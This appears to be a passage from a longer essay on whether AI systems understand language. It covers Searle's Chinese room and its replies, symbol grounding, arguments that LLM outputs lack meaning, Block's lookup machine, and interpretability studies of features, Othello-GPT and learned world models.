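The abstract of Searle's article sets out the whole argument as two premises and three consequences:

1. Intentionality in people and animals is a product of causal features of the brain.
2. Running a computer program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality.
3. So the brain can't produce intentionality merely by running a program. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
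4. Anything that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. (This follows from 1.)
5. So nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing a program. (This follows from 2 and 4.)

Searle took the first premise to be an empirical fact about brains. He used the room to argue for the second, and all his conclusions about computers depend on that premise. He reasoned that if running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese. But in the room he runs the program and still doesn't understand any Chinese.

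He also argued more generally that a program works on symbols according to their shapes, whereas a belief is defined by its content. A French speaker and an English speaker can both believe that it is raining, though their sentences for it look different. Computer programs, he wrote, "have only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that they have rules for handling symbols but the symbols don't stand for anything.

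Searle said that machines can obviously think, because people are machines. He also allowed that Martians might have intentionality with brains made of different material. The fourth proposition is therefore weaker than it sounds. A machine wouldn't need neurons, but it would need to do whatever neurons do that produces understanding, which Searle did not specify.

### The man and the system

Before publishing, Searle tried his example on AI researchers, and his article includes their replies. At Berkeley, he was told that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stocks of Chinese symbols, and that the system understands the story even though the man doesn't.

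Searle replied by imagining that the man memorises the rules and does all the calculations in his head. He could then leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either, "because the system is just a part of him". Searle added that anyone who credits the system with understanding because it gives the right outputs for its inputs will have trouble denying understanding to a stomach, which also processes inputs and can be described as running a program.

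John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, replied in a single page, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He compared the man to Mr Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy thought that the process does, provided that it meets "certain other conditions for understanding", which he didn't list there.

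Suppose the man has memorised the rules and a stranger hands him a note in Chinese saying that the back of his coat is on fire. Following his rules, he writes a reply that thanks the stranger and asks for a bucket of water. If a friend then asks him in English whether anything is burning, he says no. The information about the fire shaped his written reply, but he doesn't have it. So we can't infer that a process inside a man lacks information just because the man lacks it, and the same goes for understanding. But the case doesn't show that the process understands the note, because its symbol for fire leads only to other symbols and doesn't make anybody take off the coat.

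Searle complained that the systems reply assumes what it needs to prove, that something must understand Chinese because the answers are right. But he made a similar assumption when he wrote that the Chinese part of the man knows only which squiggle follows which. That describes what the man knows about the symbols, and the question is whether the process knows anything more. The room shows that someone can carry out a program for answering Chinese questions without understanding Chinese, but not that nothing in the room understands it.

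More recently, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the usual replies to Searle dispute who understands without first defining understanding, and it examines what the rules would have to contain. A Chinese speaker can ask the room to add any two numbers. Even if the numbers run only from 0 to 9,999, there are 100 million possible questions, and a printed list with 50 answers to a page would fill two million pages. No finite list could cover every number, but the rules for adding column by column and carrying fit on one page. So the rule book must contain a method of adding. Searle could accept this without changing his mind. He held that an ordinary computer can type "4" when asked for 2 plus 2 and have no idea that "4" means 4.

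Another reply, which Searle heard at Yale, puts the computer inside a robot, with a television camera to see with and arms and legs to move, so that the program does something very much like perceiving, walking and hammering nails. Searle first pointed out that anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that understanding is only a matter of handling symbols, since the reply adds a causal connection with the world. Then he imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. He follows the same kind of rules as before and understands no more. This rejoinder has the same weakness as his reply about memorising the rules, because it again covers only what the man inside understands.

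Searle conceded that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range, it would be rational, even irresistible, to believe that it had intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would drop that belief once we learned that a formal program explained everything it did. He gave a similar answer to people who asked, much as Turing had, how we know that anyone else understands. The issue, he said, was what we are attributing to other people when we say they understand, rather than how we can tell that they do.

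Perhaps the hardest case for Searle is a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man producing the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a vast network of water pipes, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. But a computer simulation of someone doing long division does produce the quotient. Much of the disagreement is about whether understanding is more like rain or more like division, and Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't settle that.

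### Where Searle and Dennett disagree

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a persistent critic of Searle, denied that people have original intentionality. He asked readers to consider an American vending machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state, which we might loosely say means "this is a quarter". If a metal slug puts it into the same state, the machine has made a mistake. The owner then ships the machine to Panama, where people use it to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, a local coin that also puts it into that state. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and accepting an American quarter is a mistake.

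Few people would object to this account of a vending machine, but Dennett thought it also applied to people. He argued that natural selection shaped human beings much as engineers shape machines, and that our internal states are about food, predators and other people because of how they help us survive and reproduce. He imagined someone who wants to survive into a distant century and builds a robot to look after her while she hibernates. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that she can't foresee. If its goals and beliefs have only derived intentionality because it exists to serve her, then so do ours, because we exist to serve our genes in the same sense.

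Genes don't mean anything, so it is unclear what our intentionality could derive from. Critics have also pointed out that if nothing has original intentionality, calling ours derived doesn't distinguish it from anything. Dennett could give up the word "derived" without losing much. His main claim was that a state is about something because of the job it does, and that people have no deeper kind of aboutness that machines lack.

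Searle and Dennett agreed that the vending machine's states have meaning only through what people use it for, and that an artificial machine could in principle understand. They disagreed about whether there is any fact about what a state means beyond its job, its history and its effects. Searle thought there must be, because otherwise observers could decide that a hurricane has a mind and a person doesn't. McCarthy was closer to Dennett. He thought we can usefully ascribe beliefs to a thermostat when that is the best way to express what we know about it, as when we tell a child that a candle will "fool" it into thinking the room is too hot. Searle held that any theory of mind on which thermostats have beliefs is false.

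Dennett's view doesn't make understanding easy to achieve, though. SAM used its symbol for lobster only to produce sentences about stories, not to find, cook or eat a lobster. So someone who agrees with Dennett can still say that SAM understood next to nothing about restaurants, for reasons that might not apply to a better program.

### Learning a language from text

Searle's argument was meant to apply to any program. A narrower one concerns systems that learn only from words. Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked how the meaning of symbols could belong to a system itself, rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, where looking up a word leads only to more Chinese words. An English speaker might eventually make some progress, since she could guess that the language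 has words for water and mother. A learner with no first language and no experience of the world would have nothing to start from.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains Harnad's proposed solution, which starts with the senses. A creature first forms a sensory copy of what it sees and then keeps the features that separate one category of thing from another. Names for these categories give it a basic stock of grounded words, which connect directly to things, and it can build the rest by combining them. A child who can pick out horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is by hearing that it is a horse with stripes. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a written dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes a Turing test that uses only words from one in which a robot would also have to deal with the things its words refer to.

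Harnad was writing about programs whose symbols have arbitrary shapes. Language models work with lists of numbers (vectors), and training moves the vectors of words used in similar contexts close together. So a model's vector for "scorched" isn't arbitrary, and it probably lies close to the one for "burned". But this closeness relates the word only to other words, not to anything hot. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models therefore face their own version of Harnad's problem. They also point out that Harnad's problem differs from Searle's, since Harnad wanted to know how a system's symbols could mean anything, whether or not the system understood them.

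Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in their much-discussed paper *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; "NLU" stands for natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation between the expressions in a language and the communicative intents that people use those expressions to convey. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the wish that somebody open a particular window. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it. A model that learns only by predicting text sees the expressions but never the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how they match up, however much text it sees.

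"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, and illustrates this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well, since the replies only have to be plausible. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar conversations. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus can't give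 any useful help because it doesn't know what a stick or a bear is.

Searle grants the machine perfect answers, whereas Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on text will fail a sensitive enough test. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Their prediction now looks weak, because chatbots give sensible advice about bears. They can also answer odd questions that are probably new to them, such as how to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and some grass, an example that the researcher Keyon Vafa gave in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). These answers are much better than "Cool idea, great job!", though Vafa doubts that such successes always reflect a stable picture of the world.

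One reason for the improvement is that text contains a lot of information about people's intents. The octopus heard two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes accounts by people who met bears, told others to back away slowly, and explained why. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text makes no difference to their argument, but it has greatly improved performance on tasks they expected models to fail. Another reason is that developers also train current chatbots on people's judgements of their replies, and often on images. Bender and Koller accepted in 2020 that a system might learn some meaning from more than plain text, such as a reading test with marked answers, or computer code that comes with examples of correct inputs and outputs. So their argument, even if sound, no longer covers most of the chatbots that people use.

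### Words without intentions

Suppose an ant crawling across sand leaves a trail that looks like Winston Churchill. The late Harvard philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the ant hasn't drawn Churchill. Looking like him isn't enough, because the ant knows nothing about him. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye think that a chatbot's sentences are like the ant's trail. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a short argument:

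1. Words that someone or something produces have a definite meaning only if the producer has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models don't have such intentions.
3. So the words that language models produce are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Sita thinks a flying animal is stuck in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window," but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners think she means the cricket bat, which would make the sentence true. Yet most people would judge that what she said was false. So her intention fixes what "bat" meant, even when another reading is more natural. A speaker's intentions also settle which variety of English she is using. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think that people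 form these intentions deliberately or could describe them. A child has them when her concept of a bat, rather than some other concept, leads her to say the word.

The case for the second premise is weaker. One argument is that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but this is true only of the initial vector, which the model's layers then adjust to the context. Another argument is that training rewards the model only for predicting tokens, so any intentions it had would be about tokens. But natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for leaving descendants, and we have intentions about many other things. What a process rewards doesn't tell us everything about what the resulting system represents. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also observe that programs with the same design can process proteins or brain scans, and that nothing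 in the vectors labels them as language. This is true, but nothing in a single nerve impulse labels it as hearing or sight either.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that chatbots' replies seem meaningful because readers supply an "ersatz" meaning, interpreting the words as if a competent speaker had produced them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat can, naturally takes "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant and false. She may learn something this way, even though on their view the reply had no meaning.

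### Words that inherit their reference

Many philosophers of language think that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain why the same might be true of language models. They ask us to imagine ants whose trails in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a text message with the same words from Luke, who has just read the sentence in a short article, his only source on the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence is false, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke has still made a claim about Peano, though a false one, whereas the ants' trails don't refer to anyone.

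Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano even though Luke has never met him and his only substantial belief about him is true of somebody else. It refers to Peano because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it traces back to the man. Putnam pointed out that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use both words correctly, since she relies on people who can. If reference works this way, a language model's lack of experience with elms doesn't by itself stop its word "elm" from referring to them, because the history of the text it learned from leads back to the trees.

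The question, then, is whether a language model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word takes an intention to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke, who helped develop the view that reference depends on a word's history. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but they suggest it could be very slight, and they warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children. They also describe Izzy, a man who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. If Izzy wrote "Get me out of here!", few people would say that his words were meaningless. The example may be persuasive largely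 because Izzy is a person, who presumably wants to get out.

Even if the words in a chatbot's replies refer, that is little evidence of understanding, because reference requires so little. Luke can refer to Peano while understanding nothing about incompleteness. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who are optimistic that some language models' internal states connect to the world in the right way, say that this wouldn't by itself amount to understanding.

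### Libraries and librarians

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether a language model is more like a library, which contains information but understands none of it, or a good librarian, who understands at least some of it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that language models are a "cultural technology" like the printing press, which passes on what people have written without adding ideas of its own. Lederman and Mahowald call a version of this view "bibliotechnism" and examine whether it can explain what the models do.

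They start with copies of a text. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her words have basic meaning, which only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The same sentence in a printed copy has derivative meaning, which it gets from the original. No one needs to supervise the copying. If a faulty photocopier accidentally copies a loose page from the book, the words on the copy still refer to Shakespeare.

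But most of what a chatbot writes is new, so it can't be copied from existing text. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a new sentence can still have derivative meaning if the process that produced it passes on the right features of the text it learned from. A program that picks single words at random from human writing fails this test. Each word it copies has a meaning, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is a fluke and means nothing as a whole. Language models reliably produce intelligible sentences because they learned from intelligible ones, and they would presumably produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish. On this view, a model can write new, meaningful sentences and still be like a library, because their meaning derives from the text it learned from.

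Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the models are sensitive only to statistical patterns. If another community's writing matched ours mark for mark but meant something completely different, a model trained on it would turn out exactly like ours. That is correct, but it doesn't show that either model's words are meaningless. Someone who thinks that words get their reference from their history would say that each model's words mean what they mean in the community that wrote its text, just as two identical photocopiers can copy books in different languages.

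Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give facts about them under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre. But presumably no human writer had called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. A simple explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory Dennett defended, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who takes this theory seriously should treat the example as some evidence that the model is a librarian.

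The new name isn't strong evidence that GPT-4 is more like a librarian than a library. The user set up the game and decided that the name would stand for whoever the model described, so its reference may have come from her. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a machine had produced the same prompt by chance, but people's intuitions about such an unlikely case are weak evidence. It also isn't clear that GPT-4 had anyone in mind when it wrote the name. As in the game of twenty questions, it may not have chosen anyone until the later details singled out Robespierre. The case for the librarian view would be stronger if a system wrote his name in private notes before inventing the new one.

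### Cameras, tools and robots

Some, but not all, of these arguments would become obsolete once language models can see and move about.

| Source | Premise | Would cameras, tools or a robot body remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Running a program is never enough for understanding | No |
| Harnad | The system's symbols connect only to other symbols | Yes, if its words build on an ability to recognise things |
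| Bender and Koller | The system learns only from the form of language | Yes, to the extent that the new data reveal what speakers mean |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | The system has no intentions about things in the world | Only in part, since some of their reasons concern how it processes text |

Tools make the clearest difference to Bender and Koller's argument. In one of their examples, a model learns from a huge collection of Java programs without ever seeing what any of them does. They thought it absurd to expect such a model to work out a program's output. A model that can run programs and read the results has the information this one lacked. In another example, they said that a model trained on text and unrelated photographs couldn't say how many dogs in a picture were jumping. Developers now train many models on captioned pictures, which link text to images.

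Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's states to refer to things. To a model, a photograph is another list of numbers, and learning which captions go with which photographs could be only learning which numbers go together. They put more weight on training with human feedback, because people who mark a reply as false are judging it by how the world is. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that this training is essential, since models without it also produce text that seems meaningful.

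Some philosophers think a machine would need far more than a camera to understand. Cheryl Chen of Harvard told the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being "kind of embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT isn't. Someone who says that it is raining, for example, has usually felt rain and may have forgotten an umbrella. Chen might mean that understanding requires a body and a history, which a robot could have. She might instead mean that it requires experience, which is a separate requirement, and no list of a robot's equipment could show that the robot meets it.

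### Summaries

The chatbot told the woman that the fire had started inside her kitchen wall. On the view that words inherit their reference, that sentence was about her wall because it came from a report about her wall. A summary is one of the easiest cases for this view because its source is in the context window.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye may have to agree. They consider the sentence "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, which is true only if the speaker means tall for his age. They say that when a language model produces such a sentence, nothing settles what it is comparing him with unless the model is relying on something the user wrote, as it does in a summary. They also accept that a photocopy of a book has meaning because the copier preserves the meaning of the original, but they deny that a copy too careless to preserve it has meaning. Whether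 a summary has meaning would then depend largely on whether the model reliably preserves the meaning of its sources, which people can check by comparing summaries with their sources.

A summary can mislead even if it keeps the original meaning. A doctor writes that Malik is quite tall for a boy of five, and a chatbot shortens this to "Malik is quite tall." The summary may still mean that he is tall compared with other five-year-olds, but a reader who sees only that sentence may picture a tall man.

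A photocopier preserves meaning and understands nothing. An accurate summary could likewise carry meaning from the investigator, who understood the fire, to the woman, who might come to understand it, even if the system that wrote the summary did not. This is an objection only to the view that producing an accurate summary is sufficient for understanding. A system that can also answer the woman's questions about circuit breakers may still be more than a copier.

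Searle's argument rules out even partial understanding in a system that is only running a program. He wrote that his own understanding of German is partial, but that a computer's understanding is "zero". If he is right, FRUMP understood nothing when it produced "The United States has met with Cuba", and a current chatbot would understand nothing even if it summarized a paper flawlessly and then answered a hundred difficult questions about it. Lehnert's claim that answering questions is the strongest possible demonstration of understanding would be false of programs, though it could still be true of students, whose brains have the causal powers that Searle thought necessary. However good a performance was, it wouldn't count as understanding, and it wouldn't be good evidence of understanding once we knew that a program accounted for all of it.

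The argument makes failures irrelevant too. Searle assumed a machine that makes no mistakes, so a chatbot's blunders don't prove him right, though people sometimes cite them as proof. FRUMP's report that Amin had sent troops into Tanzania showed that the program read the news poorly, but on Searle's view it would have understood no more if it had got the invasion the right way round. Someone who accepts his argument therefore needs another word for the difference between FRUMP and a system that gets such things right. That difference is large, and it matters to anyone who reads the summary.

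His argument also doesn't help us decide which machines to trust. Searle thought his adding machine understood nothing about numbers, but that is no reason to check its sums by hand.

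## The view that understanding depends on how the answers are produced

Searle held that no program understands, whatever goes on inside it. Other philosophers think we should examine what goes on inside, because two systems could give the same answers while only one of them understands. Ned Block made the classic argument for this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he described a machine that would pass Turing's oral examination by looking up every reply.

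### A machine made of stored conversations

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of different conversations that fit into an hour is finite, though enormous. Block supposed that a very large team of programmers lists every one in which at least one party's remarks are sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her at a teletype and asked her silly questions. They record the list on tape, and the machine uses it like this:

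1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds every conversation on the tape that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator replies with C.
4. The machine finds every conversation that begins with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in the same way until the hour is up.

Block described a machine that gives a sensible reply to whatever an interrogator asks, because somebody has already thought of that conversation and stored the reply on a tape. He held that the machine nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who put the pun on the tape. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that both face brilliant play that is not his own.

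Block wrote about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, but his argument applies just as well to understanding. LOOK-UP, with its table of falling objects, is a small machine of the same kind. Chen and colleagues think any account of understanding should explain what, if anything, such a table lacks.

Block's conclusion is narrower than Searle's. He accepted that people might one day build a machine whose intelligence was its own, by giving it general ways of learning and solving problems. He also didn't think that an intelligent being must work as we do. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, though their minds process information differently, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He claimed only that some ways of producing sensible replies don't count as intelligent, and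 he admitted that he couldn't say what the missing "richness" of processing consists of.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine, and Block did the calculation himself. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

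Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. Defining intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly is a claim about a concept, and an imaginary case can refute it. If someone defined a widow as a woman who lives alone, we could show the mistake by imagining a woman who lives alone and has never married. Block also suggested ways to shrink the tape, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or imitating an ordinary person who gets bored and rambles. He conceded that these tricks only postpone the problem, because every extra exchange multiplies the number of possible conversations.

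This reply defends a point about definitions well. It is much weaker against someone who treats conversation as evidence of understanding, because evidence only has to rule out explanations that could be true. Block's figures support Hinton's point that language models can't be giant phrase tables. Storing one number for each of the 10¹⁵ sensible sentences would take a thousand models with a trillion connections each, and that would cover only the interrogator's opening remark.

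Some AI researchers would add a condition to the definition. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, so a defender of Turing could require a system to reply sensibly without such an explosion. Block pointed out that this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the system.

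*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply by the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, rejects the argument altogether. It maintains that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. One possible difference in behaviour is that the machine's tape runs out when the hour ends, while Aunt Bertha could go on talking. Block had considered this and replied that programmers could prepare a tape for any fixed length of time, and that people have limits too, since nobody could pass an examination that lasted five hundred years. A critic can answer that Aunt Bertha stops only because she gets tired or dies, whereas the machine has no replies left. But that is a difference in their internal workings, which is what Block argues intelligence depends on.

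### Three levels of understanding

The view that understanding depends on how answers are produced needs an account of which processes count. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) offer one in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, based on mechanistic interpretability, which is research into how trained networks compute their outputs. They start from the common idea that understanding means seeing connections, and distinguish three levels of understanding by what the connections link.

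| Level | What the network needs inside it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal feature that responds to the same thing under many descriptions | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Links between features that match the facts, updated as the facts change | The position in a board game |
| Principled | A compact procedure that produces the answers to a whole class of cases | Adding hours on a clock |

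A feature is a pattern in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers compute as it processes an input. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including mentions in various languages, photographs and the phrase "the colored bridge in SF". It reached its strongest values only for that bridge. The researchers then set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." So the feature affects what the model writes, as well as responding to the bridge in its input.

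At the next level, the network learns links between its features, such as one that activates "in San Francisco" whenever "Golden Gate Bridge" is strongly active. These links give it a stock of fixed facts. A more demanding version requires the network to track a changing situation.

A clear example of principled understanding comes from a tiny network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the training data contained only some of them. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest, as LOOK-UP would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Nanda's group analysed its internal workings and found that it now turned each number into an angle and combined the angles, so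 that going past 112 brought it back to 0 automatically. They had penalised large weights during training, which favours compact solutions, and this penalty gradually removed the memorised sums.

Beckmann and Queloz connect this with the idea that understanding is compression, because one short procedure replaced thousands of stored answers. The case is very clear, but the network could do nothing else. Language models contain related mechanisms. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. The module works on circular representations of numbers, and the model also uses it for months, for example to work out which month comes six months after August.

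### A network that keeps track of a board

The best-studied example of tracking a changing situation comes from the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Since one move can flip discs in several directions, a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

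Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from such lists. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but its predictions were reliably legal. Li's group had kept all games that began with the move C5, a quarter of all possible games, out of training. The predictions were legal in those games too, so the network wasn't repeating memorized games.

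To find out whether the network kept a record of the board, Li's group used probes, which are separate, much smaller programs that learn to read information from a network's activations. They trained the probes on activations from many games, labelled with the correct state of each square, and then tested them on new games. Linear probes, which only add up the activations with different weights, had high error rates, but more flexible probes got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong.

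Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes were nearly perfect when trained to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of as black or white. A disc that stays black changes between "mine" and "yours" at every turn, so a search for one fixed pattern meaning "black" misses it.

Both groups also changed the network's activations to alter its internal board, for instance by turning a black disc white, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one, which is good evidence that it was using its internal board to choose moves. Its predictions seemed to depend less on that board in the last moves of a game, though, and Nanda's group suspected that simpler rules were more efficient once few squares remained. Later work found narrow rules elsewhere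 in the network, including one that updates particular squares only when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks of this sort can use the board for anything besides the next move. They labelled every possible board 0 or 1 at random, trained a network briefly on a few labelled games, and looked at how it extended the labels to other games. Two games can reach the same board by different moves, and a network that relies on the board should give them the same label. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) trained on 20 million games scored 0.703, and one that started the labelling task untrained scored 0.708. On giving different labels to different boards, they scored 0.624 and 0.843 respectively. Learning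 to play had not improved either score, though about 90% of the moves that the trained networks rated most likely were legal.

In another test, Vafa's group trained a network of a different design to output the whole board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. This makes sense, because training on next moves rewards a network only for tracking as much of the board as it needs to predict the next move.

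These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Li's and Nanda's experiments show that a network's internal representation of the board guides its choice of moves, and Vafa's show that a network may be unable to use that representation for a new purpose. Most people would expect someone who understood an Othello position to be able to use it for both.

### Good predictions from the wrong map

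Vafa had found a similar problem in a model that he and his colleagues trained on directions around Manhattan. He told the Harvard Gazette that the model gave correct routes 99% of the time, but when they pieced together the map that its answers implied, they found invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal streets cutting through the city's grid. The map also changed depending on whether the model had just turned left or right. Unlike a visitor with an accurate map, a model like this one might not find a way round a closed street, and its 99% accuracy would not reveal that weakness.

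The main experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* concerns planets because the history of astronomy illustrates the difference Vafa's group wanted to test, between predicting something and explaining it. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths very accurately by treating them as ellipses, but he couldn't explain why they had that shape. Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from his law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies grows with their masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them, and the same law applied to much else.

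Vafa's group simulated 10 million solar systems, turned the planets' positions into 20 billion tokens and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict what came next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. A network that already used forces to make its predictions should have needed little more than that, but this one's forces were badly wrong.

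They also trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law the model's answers followed. Five samples gave five different laws, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so the distance between the planet and its sun made no difference. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

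This network had only processed coordinates. A chatbot has learned from physics textbooks and can state Newton's law, so the experiment doesn't show what chatbots lack. But it does weaken Hinton's argument that a system has to understand to predict very well. He could answer that text is harder to predict than orbits and leaves less room for shortcuts. That may be true, but someone would have to show it.

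In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues identified part of what had gone wrong. Vafa's group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. At the start of training, interval 3,500 was therefore no more closely related to interval 3,501 than to interval 12. Even after training, the network's internal representation of positions was so distorted that a circular orbit appeared as a set of fuzzy clouds. Without reliable distances, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

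Liu's group instead gave small transformers the plain coordinates, with some noise added during training so that errors wouldn't build up. The predictions improved, but Newton's force still didn't appear clearly when the network could use the last 100 positions. Probes recovered the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force only roughly, at about 0.9, so the network had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits. When it could use only the last two positions, probes recovered the force at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9.

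Two positions are enough because of how Newton's law works. If no force acted on a planet, it would repeat its last step exactly. Gravity bends that step towards the sun, so for a short interval Δt, to a close approximation:

next position = current position + (current position − previous position) + (Δt)² × acceleration

The acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. Liu's group used units in which the sun's pull at distance 1 equals 1, and recorded the planet's position every 0.2 units of time. For a planet circling at distance 1, gravity therefore shifts each step by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 towards the sun, and the formula's prediction is off by about 0.0001. A network that can use only two positions almost has to learn something like this rule, whereas one that can use a hundred can fit a curve through them.

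The network that fitted ellipses made the better predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone judging by scores would have chosen this Keplerian network, as Dr Benchmark chose LOOK-UP over EQUATION. Liu's group argue that accurate prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient, and speculate that only a Newtonian model would cope with situations unlike its training data. This is plausible, because if an asteroid hit the planet, most of the hundred stored positions would lie on the old orbit, while the two-position rule would be correct again almost at once. But Kepler did understand something about the planets, though less than Newton. The ellipse is a real feature of the orbit, and summing up a hundred points in a few measurements is very different from looking them up.

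### Adding one way and explaining another

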